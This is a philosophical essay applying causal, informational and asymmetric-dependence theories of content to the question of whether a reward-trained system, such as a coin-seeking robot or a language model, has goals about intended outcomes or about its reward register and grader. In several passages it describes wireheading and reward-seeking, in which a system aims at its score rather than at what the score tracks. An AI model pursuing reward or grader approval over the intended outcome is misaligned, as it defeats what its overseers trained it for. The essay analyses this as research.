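# Theories of Mental Content and What an AI System's Goals Are About

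## Goals, content and the chain from the world to the reward signal

A theory of mental content explains what makes an inner state about one thing and not another, such as why one pattern of brain activity is a thought about rain and another is a thought about Rome. The modern discussion usually starts from Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century Austrian philosopher who made "direction toward an object" the mark of the mental. Philosophers developed several of the theories now in dispute in the 1980s, with people, frogs and bacteria in mind. The same question now arises for artificial systems that engineers train by scoring what they do. Such a system may come to pursue the outcome that the score was supposed to track, or the score itself. During training, the system normally gets both together, so good behaviour doesn't show which one it is pursuing. The difference shows only once there is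 a way to get the score without the outcome.

### Representation, vehicle and error

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a representation as a part of a cognitive system that stands for something else, often something outside the system. When someone sees a taxi coming and steps back onto the kerb, a representation of the taxi in their head is supposed to explain how the taxi in the street can affect their plan to step back. A representation's content is what it is about, or what it presents as being so. Its vehicle is the thing that carries the content, such as the firing of some neurons or a pattern of activations (the numbers that the units of an artificial network pass on to one another). In *How to think about mental content*, Egan distinguishes the two by their causal powers. The vehicle is a physical state that produces behaviour, and the content is what that state means.

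A researcher can find a vehicle without knowing its content. They may locate a pattern in a network that reliably changes what the network does, but still not know whether the pattern represents anything or, if it does, what it represents.

A state that has content can misrepresent the world. A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark moving things, and a pellet tossed past it will set off the same signal in its visual system as a fly. If the signal is about flies, or about food, the frog has misrepresented the pellet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers often regard this capacity for error as essential to genuine representation. It is also surprisingly hard to explain. If a state meant whatever caused it, the frog's signal would mean "fly or pellet" and could never be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction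 problem.

### What a belief should fit, and what should fit a goal

Most work on content has dealt with belief-like states. Goals are different, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated with a classic example, quoted in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it ought to fit the world, while a goal is like the list because the world is to be made to fit it.

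So where a belief has a truth condition, a goal has a satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that would fulfil it. On the standard view, which Farokhi Kakesh (2023) defends in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, a desire that p is satisfied if and only if p obtains. Nobody need feel satisfied. A woman who wants her letter to reach Lisbon gets what she wants when it arrives, even if she never hears of it. (This is why wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its reward signal instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track, is a puzzle about satisfaction and not only an engineering fault.)

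One problem with the standard view is that people often want something to happen in a certain way, which "p" alone leaves out. Sobel and Copp give a fitting example, though for another purpose. A football fan who wants her team to win wants it to beat its opponents, and she would not get what she wanted if an official simply awarded it the match. When an engineer writes that a robot's goal is "to get the coin", the phrase may leave out just as much.

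The difference between list and record is also hard to define. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed that a belief that p tends to disappear when its owner has a perception that not p, while a desire that p tends to persist and to dispose its owner to bring p about. Sobel and Copp reply with the examples of a man who stays sure that it will not rain under enormous black clouds, and a fan who stops wanting a team to win as soon as it starts losing. The definition could replace the perception with something strong enough to dislodge the man's belief, but that would have to be another belief, which would make the definition circular. The distinction survives this objection, but an investigator cannot establish that a state in a network is a goal merely by watching whether it outlasts contrary evidence. Some states may also be both list and record. A honeybee's dance both tells other bees where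 the nectar is and sends them there, and the states that steer simple machines could well be mixed in the same way.

Another asymmetry is that an unfulfilled goal, unlike a false belief, is not itself an error. When an agent ends up in the wrong place, its route looks the same whether it had the expected goal and a false belief about how to reach it, or a different goal and true beliefs.

### Reinforcement learning in one pass

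Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system on a numerical score, the reward. The system's policy is its rule for choosing outputs from inputs, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, given the network's weights $\theta$, which are the adjustable numbers that training changes. Letting the policy run produces a trajectory $\tau$ of situations and actions, with a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$. In the textbook formulation, which Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) set out in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, the rewards add up to a return,

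$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for weights that make the expected return as high as possible. The simplest way of doing so is to let the policy act and then to adjust the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) ,$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size. In words: after a high return, make the actions just taken more probable in the situations in which the system took them.

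Many methods also train a value estimate, a prediction of the future reward that follows from a state or an action. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the only reward is a 1 ten steps away, the correct estimate is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Three steps away from the reward, it is about 0.73. The algorithm can then base its adjustment on how much better or worse things went than the estimate predicted.

In the update formula, the reward multiplies the change in the weights, but it is not an input to $\pi_\theta$. In the usual set-up, a policy can go through its whole training without receiving a reward as input, although earlier rewards have shaped its weights. Turner (2022) emphasized this fact for methods of this type in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and suggested calling reward a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" makes it sound like something the trained system must want.

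A policy might have reward as its goal even though it has no access to reward. People have goals that concern their great-grandchildren, to whom they have no access either. To have a goal about reward, the policy would need some state in its network that represents reward. Such a state is less likely because the usual set-up gives the policy no access to reward, but it is still possible.

An ambiguity in the word "goal" underlies this dispute. The word can mean a target state, which is a state of the world that a system's actions aim to bring about, or a success metric, which is the quantity that scores states as better or worse. Reward is the success metric of the training process, which uses it to produce a policy with target states of its own. When training ends and the weights stay fixed, the policy continues to pursue its target states even if nobody computes the metric. An animal never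 stops learning, so it pursues its target states while it is still being trained. The standard formalism does not clearly separate target states from the success metric. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx writes that in this formalism "r teaches and is the target", and offers an alternative in which reward signals are observations of a value that something else determines.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Multiplying every reward by five, for example, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For Abel and Ho, rewards get their meaning from the preferences over policies that they express. This is a plausible account of the goal that a designer writes into a task. It does not establish what a state inside the trained network is about, because a network can do well on a task without containing any copy of the designer's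 preferences.

### The coin robot

One example applies to all the theories. A robot stands in a corridor. Its camera feeds a network, and the network's outputs drive the wheels. When the robot touches a coin, a switch closes and writes a 1 to a reward register, a small piece of memory. The training algorithm reads the register and adjusts the network's weights. Throughout training, the coin lies at the right-hand end of the corridor. After thousands of runs, the robot heads for it promptly every time.

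The inner state that steers the robot can be called G, a name for the vehicle that leaves its content open. G may even have no content and be only a habit of rolling right. Abel and Ho describe a test that psychologists use to tell goals from habits in rats. The experimenter moves the water in a maze, and if the rat soon stops going to the old place, that is evidence of a goal. If G passes some test of flexibility, such as getting the robot round a crate left in the corridor, it could be about at least five things.

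| What G is about | What would satisfy G | A case that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | The robot touches a coin | With its switch broken, the robot bumps into a coin in the dark, halfway along |
| The coin-like image | The camera delivers a picture of a certain sort | Someone holds a photograph of a coin in front of the lens |
| The right-hand end | The robot stands at that end | The coin is at the left, and the robot goes right |
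| The closed switch | The switch closes | A stone falls on the switch |
| The register | The register holds a 1 | A fault writes the 1 while the switch is open |

None of these cases occurs in training. The right-hand end of the corridor, the switch and the register are all training correlates, features that always accompanied the intended outcome. Turner points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever accompanies reward. Policies that aim at the coin, the end of the corridor or the register can all earn the same return, and the training algorithm selects only on the return.

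Two variants of the robot change what the network can use. In one, the register is also an input, so at each step the network receives the camera image and the last reward. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues built networks like this in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). In one of their tasks, each round gave the network a hundred plays on a pair of slot machines with unknown odds, which changed between rounds. The network received its last action, its last reward and the trial number, and the same reward also went to the algorithm that adjusted the weights. After 20,000 rounds of training, the researchers froze the weights, and the network still learned within each new round which machine paid better. It learned this more efficiently than two standard algorithms designed for the purpose. When the researchers removed the reward input, the network performed no better than chance.

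States inside such a network must carry information about reward, and they steer what it does, but that is not enough to give it a goal about reward. A driver watches the speedometer to keep to the limit and does not care where the needle points. The robot could likewise use its register as evidence that it has found a coin. The slot machine task cannot show whether a network treats reward as a goal or as evidence of something else, because reward is the only thing to achieve in that task.

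In the other variant, the system is a language model that has read about its grader, which is whatever scores the model's outputs in training or testing. Before the model receives its first reward, it has already been trained on many descriptions of reinforcement learning, scoring programs and human raters. The coin robot would have to develop a representation of its register from nothing, with little to prompt it, but the language model starts with a concept of a grader, and training could attach a goal to that concept.

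A model that sees a reward is not necessarily acting on it, however. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed language models their own earlier answers with a numerical reward beside each, and found that the answers improved from round to round with no change in the weights. They concluded that the models were optimizing the reward. Kwon and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment and found that the improvement hardly changed when they reversed the rewards, replaced them with random ones or left them out. In a stricter version, they held the earlier answers fixed and tested six models on coding problems. The true rewards beat both the reversed and the random ones in only 14 of the 360 pairings of model and problem. The models were mostly imitating the examples in the prompt. All six models were small or mid-range, and the experiment tested rewards shown in a prompt,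 not what a model has absorbed about its grader. Still, the results undercut the inference that a model pursues rewards if it improves when shown them.

### Upstream and downstream of G

Laid end to end, the original robot's causal chain runs:

coin → light → camera image → G → movement → touch → closed switch → register → weight update

The coin is distal, meaning far from the network along the chain. The camera image and the register are both proximal, meaning close to the network, but they lie on opposite sides of G and raise different problems.

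The image is among the causes of G. Why should a state be about the coin rather than the image, when it detects the coin only through the image? Philosophers call this the distality problem and have written about it extensively. A favourite example is a marine bacterium whose tiny magnets pull it down towards oxygen-free mud. The magnets respond only to the local magnetic field, so one can say that they indicate the mud or that they indicate the field. If a bar magnet lures the bacterium up to its death, the bacterium has made an error on the first description but not on the second. For human vision, the answer seems plain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object and not a stream of light, or there would be no sense in walking over to sit on it.

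The register's reading is an effect of what G brings about, and within a single run it does not cause G. Rewards from earlier runs influence the current G through the weights. The chair example doesn't help much here either, because goals often concern remote effects. For example, someone who presses a switch in a dark room does so to get light, which is a later effect of pressing it. So the register can't be ruled out as a candidate for what G is about just because it comes last in the robot's chain.

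Philosophers have mostly studied the upstream problem, but the worry about AI systems is mostly the downstream one. A theory that handles the camera image well may not help with the register. The variant in which the register is an input combines the two problems, because the last reward then helps cause G, and G helps cause the next reward.

The table also omits a distinction at the downstream end of the chain. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* distinguishes a system that wants high reward on the current episode from one that wants high reinforcement for each individual action. In the robot's case, the first goal is about the 1 in the register, and the second is about what the training algorithm does with that 1.

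## Causal and informational theories, and why they struggle with error

On the simplest account, G is about whatever causes it. Philosophers turned to causation because they wanted a naturalistic theory of content, one that explains content without appealing to more content. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Jerry Fodor (1984) stated this requirement as a template: R represents S if and only if condition C holds, where C is described without words like "means" or "intends". Causation is a good candidate for C because it belongs to the natural order if anything does.

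An older theory explained representation by resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates its weakness with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both twins equally, but it is a picture of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Causal connections also give natural signs a kind of meaning. Smoke means fire, and the rings in a stump mean the age of the tree. But if there was no fire, the smoke didn't mean fire, so natural signs of this kind can't be false. A causal theory therefore has to explain how beliefs can be.

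### The disjunction problem

The crude causal theory, as Fodor called it, is the view that a type of inner state means whatever reliably causes it. His usual example involves a horse and a cow.

1. Horses cause a certain inner symbol, H, to occur in someone. So H means "horse".
2. One dark evening, a cow in a field causes H. The natural description is that the person has mistaken a cow for a horse.
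3. But the cow caused H just as the horses did, and it was a reliable cause too, since a similar cow in similar light would have had the same effect.
4. So H correlates better with "horse or cow in the dark" than with "horse". The cow is an exception to the narrower correlation but not to the wider one.
5. If H means what reliably causes it, then H means "horse or cow in the dark". The animal in the field is a cow in the dark, so H is true of it and nobody has made a mistake.

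Cummins argues in *Covariance II* that cows can't be ruled out as too unreliable a cause, because any cause becomes reliable once the circumstances are described in enough detail, and some errors are systematic anyway. If a person always mistakes shrews for mice, for example, shrews reliably cause that person's mouse symbol.

Fodor traced the problem to causation itself. A picture can resemble a unicorn, but unicorns can't cause anything because they don't exist. If a situation S causes a representation R, then S is the case. So if S is also R's truth condition, R is true. The theory can therefore give a representation a truth condition only when that condition holds.

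If a round, shiny plastic bottle cap is placed halfway along the robot's corridor, it sets off G, and the robot rolls up against it and stops. On the crude theory, G is about coins or bottle caps. The theory was designed for perceptual beliefs, but the obvious way to extend it to goals is to say that touching whatever G is about would satisfy G. On that extension, the robot has achieved its goal by reaching the cap, and an engineer who calls the trip a malfunction is only saying that the robot didn't do what she wanted.

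### Normal conditions

Causal theorists replied that only some of a state's causes should count. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern discussion, proposed counting the causes that operate under normal conditions. He used the example of a tree, which adds one ring a year in normal weather, so twelve rings mean twelve years. The rings can misrepresent the tree's age under abnormal conditions, such as when a drought leaves a year without a ring or wood-boring insects leave marks that look like an extra one. Darkness is likewise abnormal for recognizing horses, so the cow isn't one of the causes that count.

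Fodor asked what makes the cycle of the seasons a cause and the absence of drought only a background condition. He compared a thermometer with the coin in his pocket. The thermometer works only if there is a vacuum in the tube, but nobody doubts that it represents air temperature. The coin's diameter depends on both air temperature and Fodor's body temperature. If either stays constant, the diameter tracks the other, so there is no reason to say that it represents one and that the other is background. The thermometer is different because somebody made it to measure air temperature, but a naturalistic theory can't appeal to the maker's intentions.

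A list of normal conditions would still not settle what a state means. If only horses cause the state in good light, it could mean "horse" or "horse in good light". Even if it means "horse" when the light is good, it could mean something else in the dark, where cows also cause it.

For the robot, the obvious normal conditions are those of training. These exclude the bottle cap, which never appeared in training, but they don't exclude features that correlated with the coin there. The coin always lay at the right-hand end, so under normal conditions the look of the end wall could have caused G just as well as the look of the coin.

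### Dretske's information and the learning period

Fred Dretske, who also taught at Wisconsin, gave the causal idea a more exact form in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. On his definition, a state N carries the information that F only if

$$P(F \mid N) = 1 .$$

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the definition also assumes that F was not already certain and that the connection is lawful rather than coincidental.

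Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, reports one of Dretske's reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than 0.9. If 0.9 were enough, a state could carry the information that there is a coin ahead and the information that there is a crate ahead, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that there are both. If the two are independent given the state, the probability of both is only about 0.83.

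A state usually carries many pieces of information. For example, a state that occurs only when a coin is ahead also carries the information that a solid object is ahead. Dretske took the state's content to be the most specific piece of information it carries, which in this case is that a coin is ahead.

This definition does not allow for misinformation, because if N occurs and the probability of F given N is 1, then F is the case. Dretske therefore distinguished the period in which a learner acquires a state from the period after it. During the learning period, a teacher ensures that the signals are clear, so that N occurs only when F is the case, and this fixes N's content. Later, a poor or misleading signal can cause N when F is not the case, and N then misrepresents.

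Fodor called this move "ingenious but hopeless", though some of his reasons matter less for a machine than for a child. He objected that there is no moment at which someone stops learning a symbol and starts using it, and that innate symbols, which have no learning period, could never be false. But a network stops learning when an engineer freezes its weights after the last training run, and a network that starts from random weights has few innate symbols.

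A problem that Buckner (2022) raises in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* does carry over. Learners make mistakes while they learn, and a robot that learns from reward makes a great many, so a state is almost never perfectly correlated with anything during training. If content requires a perfect correlation, few states have any. If a weaker correlation will do, too many contents qualify. A state that makes a bird peck may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all of which also go with being fed. (Dretske's later theory relies instead on the function that a state acquires in learning.)

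Fodor's main objection applies even if training was free of error. Suppose that during training G occurred exactly when there was a coin ahead. After training, a bottle cap sets off G. The weights haven't changed since the last training run, so a cap would have set off G then too. If such counterfactual cases count, training established a correlation between G and things that are either coins or caps, and the robot is not wrong about the cap. Dretske can hardly refuse to count them because, according to Fodor, he had himself argued that someone who learns the word "water" from only one of two similar liquids on their planet has a concept that covers both.

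Fodor rejected the defense that the teacher would have corrected the response to the cap. He argued that content would then depend on which responses the teacher intended to reward, and that a naturalistic theory can't assume intentions.

That criticism doesn't apply to the coin robot, because a switch and an update formula do the correcting, and neither has intentions. Suppose the cap is too light to close the switch. If caps had appeared in training, rolling up to them would have earned nothing, and training would have led the robot to pass them by. So the reply doesn't need intentions, although it gives up Dretske's original idea that content depends on the correlation between a state and the world. It also changes what G is about. The corrections separate coins from caps only because caps don't produce a 1. If the corridor had contained a stone that the robot could knock onto the switch,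 going for the stone would have earned the same reward as going for the coin. If content depends on what training would have corrected, G is at least as plausibly about the register as about the coin.

### The distality problem, with numbers

Even if bottle caps and cows in the dark didn't count, every coin would still reach G through an image. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober separate the two problems by time. The disjunction problem involves an alternative to the coin at the same moment, such as "coin or cap", while the distality problem involves earlier and later links in the causal chain. Requiring normal conditions doesn't solve the distality problem, because a coin in perfect light still produces an image.

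Information theory makes the difficulty precise. Let C be whether a coin is in view, V whether a certain feature is present in the camera image, and G whether the state G is active. The mutual information I(V; G) measures, in bits, how much one of the two reveals about the other. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. If the coin affects G only through the image feature, the data-processing inequality holds:

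$$I(C;G) \le I(V;G) .$$

The proof takes two lines. The information that the coin and the feature together give about G can be divided in two ways:

$$I(C,V;G) = I(V;G) + I(C;G \mid V) = I(C;G) + I(V;G \mid C) .$$

Once we know the feature, the coin gives no further information about G, so I(C; G | V) is zero. The last term can't be negative, and the inequality follows.

Suppose that a coin is in view half the time, that the image feature is wrong about the coin 2% of the time, and that G miscopies the feature 1% of the time. For a yes-or-no signal with error rate $e$ in both directions, the information is

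$$1 + e \log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e) .$$

With $e = 0.01$, G carries about 0.92 bits about the feature. G is wrong about the coin when exactly one of the two errors occurs, which has probability 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 0.0296. That leaves about 0.81 bits about the coin. (On Dretske's strict definition, G doesn't carry the information that a coin is there or that the feature is. Given G, their probabilities are 0.97 and 0.99.)

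So if a state is about whichever cause it correlates with best, G is about the image rather than the coin. In fact, it would be about something even closer if the feature passes through several layers of the network on its way to G, because the last of those layers correlates with G at least as well as the image does. G correlates best of all with itself, and it is not its own content only because nothing causes itself.

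Other measures of the connection have one problem or the other. Suppose half of the robot's non-empty corridors contain a coin and half contain a bottle cap, and that coins set off G 97% of the time, caps 40%, and empty corridors never. One possible rule is that G is about the thing most likely to set it off. This solves the disjunction problem, because a coin sets off G with probability 0.97 and "a coin or a cap" with probability of only about 0.69. But the image feature sets off G with probability 0.99, so the rule makes G about the image feature instead of the coin.

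Another possible rule is that G is about whatever is most likely to be present when G is active. This can favour the coin over the image, because a coin looks different from different angles, and any one view may be less probable than the coin. But when G is active, the probability of a coin is about 0.71 and the probability of "a coin or a cap" is 1, so the rule makes G about "a coin or a cap", and error is again impossible.

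Roche and Sober tested eight basic rules of this kind and 240 combinations of them. They counted a rule as passing a problem if even one assignment of probabilities gave the right answer, but none passed both problems. They found one other rule, an odd one using squared probabilities, that passes both. It fails, however, if the coin and the cap must each make G more probable, as one would expect causes to do.

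Cummins describes Dretske's 1986 reply that a more complex system may have no single proximal cause for its state to be about. If the robot also has a metal detector, and either the camera or the detector can set off G, then G may track coins better than it tracks images or detector readings. If the robot can keep learning new cues, there isn't even a fixed list of cues. But the data-processing inequality still applies to all the sensor readings taken together, and the list is fixed once the weights are frozen. The reply therefore needs a further reason to deny that G is about the combined readings, however unwieldy that content would be. It also doesn't solve the problem of bottle caps.

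Robert Rupert's 1999 theory supplies such a reason by covering only natural kinds, such as species or chemical substances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this would exclude sensory images of dogs, which would otherwise be a better candidate for the content than dogs themselves. The restriction doesn't help with the robot, because a coin isn't a natural kind either.

The same difficulty affects research on trained networks. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss findings that large models trained on different data come to organize their internal states similarly. They argue that measures of this similarity can't establish what the states represent. A probe, a small classifier that reads a feature off a network's activations, can't establish this either if it measures only information.

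### Can G be about the register?

In the original robot, the register's reading can't cause G within a run, because the 1 appears only when the robot touches the coin, after G has taken it there. Roche and Sober point out that causal theories exclude any content that could not have caused the state, including every proposition about the future. The 1s from earlier runs helped to shape the weights, but they are the same whether or not G is active now, so G carries no information about them.

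G does correlate with the later 1 in the register. The coin is a common cause, because it sets off G and is also needed to close the switch. G also sends the robot to the coin. A theorist could drop the requirement that content be a cause and look only at correlation. For this case, we can keep the earlier numbers and also assume that the wheels respond correctly to G 99% of the time and that the register ends up with a 1 exactly when there is a coin and the robot goes to it.

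| Candidate | Relation to G | Information G carries about it |
|---|---|---|
| Image feature | Nearby cause | 0.92 bits |
| Coin | More distant cause | 0.81 bits |
| Movement of the wheels | Nearby effect | 0.92 bits |
| The 1 in the register | Distant effect that shares a cause with G | 0.88 bits |

The register matches G better than the coin does because of how the robot behaves. If G fails to respond to a coin, the robot usually stays where it is and the register stays at 0. G is then wrong about the coin but still matches the register. The register is ruled out if content must be a cause, but otherwise it is a better candidate than the coin. Neither result depends on whether the robot would choose the coin or the 1 if it could have only one.

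Excluding future contents would rule out too many goals, because anything an agent wants and doesn't yet have is in the future, including touching the coin. A causal theorist can say that goals get their contents from representations of things that do cause them. No unicorn ever caused a thought, but horses and horns have, and a thought about unicorns could be built from representations of those. A goal about future reward would likewise need a part that represents reward. The original robot has nothing to build that part from, because no state in its network responds to the register. On this view, its lack of access to reward rules out a goal about reward, rather than only making one less likely. A small lamp on the register, in view of the camera, would be enough to make such a goal possible.

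When the register is an input, some state in the network, L, follows the last reading. The reading also carries information about the switch, the touch and the coin, but it is causally closer to L than they are. If they affect L only through the register, L carries at least as much information about the register as about any of them. On a best-correlation theory, L therefore can't be about the coin rather than the register, however the network uses L. The same would be true of a robot that used the register only as evidence of coins. By the same rule, the driver watching the speedometer would be thinking about the needle, not the speed.

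A language model's causal connection to graders is less direct. Graders led people to write about them, and the writing shaped the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models do have the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback. But the text comes between the graders and the model, so a best-correlation theory favours the words over the graders as what the model represents.

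It also matters whether a state is supposed to be about one particular grader or about graders in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes theories like Stampe's, on which the causal relation holds between individuals, from theories like Fodor's, on which it holds between properties. The program that scores a model may be newer than everything the model has read, in which case it has no effect on the model until it gives its first score. On a theory like Stampe's, no state of the model could be about that program before then in the way that the photograph is of Judy. On a theory like Fodor's, a state could already be about graders in general, and the model could pick out its own grader by description, as whatever scores its answers.

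## Fodor's asymmetric dependence, and its use as a test of goals

A bottle cap sets off G because it looks like a coin, and a robot that ignored coins would presumably ignore caps too. Fodor built his theory of content on this kind of dependence, publishing it in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revising it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). Stampe and Dretske had looked for special circumstances, such as normal conditions or a learning period, in which only the right things cause a state. Fodor instead asked which of a state's causes the others depend on.

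One thing depends asymmetrically on another if it can't happen without the other, but the other can happen without it. In an example from Lancaster University's *Fodor*, nobody can page a person who has no name, but people can have names without anyone paging them.

### The conditions

On Fodor's theory, the symbol H means "horse" if four conditions hold.

1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. If anything other than a horse causes H, it does so only because horses do. If horses stopped causing H, the other things would stop too, but horses could go on causing H if the other things stopped.
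3. This dependence holds between the laws as they are now, whatever the history behind them.
4. At least one horse has actually caused H. (Fodor added this condition later.)

Hilary Putnam explains in *A Theory of Reference* that these laws hold only when other things are equal, like a geologist's generalizations and unlike the laws of physics.

The second condition allows for error. A cow in the dark sets off H only because it looks like a horse. If horses stopped setting off H, cows in the dark would stop too. But if the person learned to tell the two apart, horses would still set off H. So H means "horse", and the person has made a mistake about the cow. The rival content "horse or cow in the dark" fails because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the law connecting that wider class with H holds only because horses cause H.

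Fodor thought his theory had another advantage over theories that rely on special circumstances, because it allows for what he called the robustness of meaning. A symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it. In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian gives the example of someone whose thought that platypuses aren't mammals leads them to think that cows are. The second thought is about cows and isn't a mistake, even though no cow caused it. Fodor's theory allows for this because other thoughts can bring cows to mind only if the symbol is already connected with cows.

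The third condition excludes cases in which one connection merely grew out of another. Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell only because food used to follow the bell, but its saliva doesn't mean "food". In *Covariance II*, Cummins describes Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she practises on shrews and never sees a mouse. Nobody would have trained her on shrews if the tribe hadn't wanted mice, and she couldn't respond to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews. The dependence runs both ways, so on Fodor's theory her symbol should mean "mouse or shrew", although she is plainly trying to catch a mouse. Fodor replied that only her present dispositions count. Cummins found this rather ad hoc, but the restriction to present laws is useful when the question is about goals.

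### Which connection breaks?

It is not clear that the dependence runs only one way. Cummins argues this using the example of mice and shrews, and the same argument applies to coins and caps. Coins and caps both activate G because they share a coin-like appearance, and there are three ways to interfere with this.

| What changes | Do coins still set off G? | Do caps still set off G? |
|---|---|---|
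| The network stops responding to the coin-like look | No | No |
| Caps come to look different | Yes | No |
| Coins come to look different | No | Yes |

Fodor needs the claim "if coins didn't set off G, caps wouldn't either" to be true, and it is true in the first row but not the third. He also needs the converse, "if caps didn't set off G, coins wouldn't either", to be false, and it is false in the second row but not the first. Cummins concedes that one could write a rule for choosing the rows, but doubts that it would explain why a state means what it does.

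The rule is hard to justify in the robot's case. Further training could teach the network to respond only to coins or only to caps, and its present weights need not make either change smaller than the other. Coins are special only in the robot's history, which the third condition excludes.

Putnam raises a similar doubt about the word "soldier". Soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers both prompt its use. If the pretenders no longer prompted it, the most likely explanation would be that the word had changed its meaning, in which case real soldiers would no longer prompt it either. Fodor could imagine people who always see through the pretence, but their world would be very unlike ours.

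Other counterexamples involve causes that don't depend on anything in the outside world. A well-placed electrode could set off a brain state about horses whether or not horses do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that the second condition would therefore almost never be satisfied. Fodor can answer that the condition covers only things that actually cause the state, and electrodes rarely do. But an engineer can write a value directly into a network's activations. If she did this to G even once, G would have a cause that doesn't depend on coins. On Fodor's conditions, G would then lose its content, which is hard to believe.

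Fodor added the fourth condition to handle a different kind of case, Boghossian's example of a substance on Pluto that no human could ever distinguish from water. The substance would trigger our symbol for water in any circumstances we could reach, so the first three conditions don't exclude it. The fourth does, because it requires an actual cause and nobody has encountered the substance. Boghossian objects that traces of it might exist in our own lakes, where they would be an impurity in the water and not part of what "water" means. Another problem is that the condition prevents a symbol for something that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn, from being simple.

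### Does the dependence presuppose meaning?

H is a physical event in a brain, and presumably many things could cause it. Why could a cow cause it only because horses can? The obvious answer is that the person mistakes the cow for a horse, but that assumes that H already means "horse".

Fodor replied that a theory of content requires only that the asymmetric dependence exist. The mechanism that maintains it may well involve beliefs and inferences, as long as the theory's conditions for content don't mention them. Cummins compares this with defining caloric, the heat fluid of early chemistry, as whatever increases in a pan of tap water on a lighted stove. The definition isn't circular, but it doesn't explain what caloric is.

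Boghossian attacks the reply more directly. He restates the theory in terms of possible worlds, which Fodor distrusted but sometimes used. In this version, H means "horse" if there is a world where horses set off H and nothing else does, and that world is closer to ours than any world where other things set off H and horses don't. He then asks, "closer with respect to what?"

Suppose there is a liquid, XYZ, that people can't tell from water. Fodor argued that a world where "water" tracks only XYZ is further from ours than a world where it tracks only H₂O. In both worlds people must be able to tell the liquids apart, but in the XYZ world they must also have lost their disposition to use "water" for the kind of stuff found around them. Boghossian answers that the physical changes may be very unequal. A slight alteration to the nose might let people smell XYZ anywhere, while making H₂O unmistakable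 might take enormous changes. The XYZ world could then be physically closer to ours. Ranking the H₂O world closer would require giving special weight to people's intentions about the word, and intentions already have content. I don't think it follows that no physical measure could work, but Fodor did not provide one.

### The proximal objection, and a register with one value

The distality problem arises for Fodor's theory too. If cows changed their appearance, they would stop causing the thought of a cow, but their old look would still cause it. If the look stopped causing the thought, cows that people recognize by sight would stop causing it too. The theory therefore implies that the thought is about the look, not the cow.

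Fodor replied that no particular look is needed. Given suitable background beliefs, "the barest whiff or glimpse of cow can do the job", and so can a hoofprint or a remark by a farmer. He held that such an open-ended list of stimuli can't be what a simple symbol means. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, dispute his reasons for excluding proximal content. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that having many routes may just create a different problem. If cows stopped causing the thought, each look and sound could still cause it, and if one look stopped causing it, cows could still cause it by other routes. No law would then be the one on which all the others depend, so the theory would give the thought no content.

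Boghossian points out that the reply also works against Fodor. If background beliefs can connect almost any stimulus with thoughts of cows, they can also connect almost any other animal with those thoughts. Someone who believes there are no currawongs in Australia may see one there and think "magpie". A world in which only magpies cause that thought would have to exclude every belief that could mislead the thinker, and it is hard to specify those beliefs without mentioning their content.

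The list of stimuli for the robot's camera is very long but finite. Even a camera with 64 pixels and 256 shades of grey can deliver 2⁵¹² different images, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Once the weights are frozen, each image either sets off G or doesn't, and the network determines which ones do. Fodor could therefore no longer say that the list is open-ended, though he could still say that such a jumble of images can't figure in a law.

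The reply fails altogether for the register, because the register is a single variable that holds a 0 or a 1, not an endless list of routes. In the variant where the register is an input, a state L follows the last reading. If the engineer disconnects the switch from the register, coins no longer set off L, but a 1 in the register still does. If she disconnects the register from the network, neither does. The coin's connection with L therefore depends on the register's, and not the other way round.

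Fodor had another reply, which he made about causal chains in general. If everything that causes a state must act through one link, the state lacks robustness with respect to that link, so the link isn't its content. On this view, L isn't about the register if only the register can set off L. But that wouldn't make L about the coin, because the register can set off L without a coin.

A language model's idea of a grader is more like a person's idea of a cow. A scoring rubric, a file of unit tests or an oddly precise instruction could each make the model think of graders, depending on what else it takes to be true. Its prompts have a maximum length, so the number of possible texts is finite, but no particular wording is essential. Fodor's reply is therefore more plausible for the language model than for the robot, although the robot has the simpler connection to its reward.

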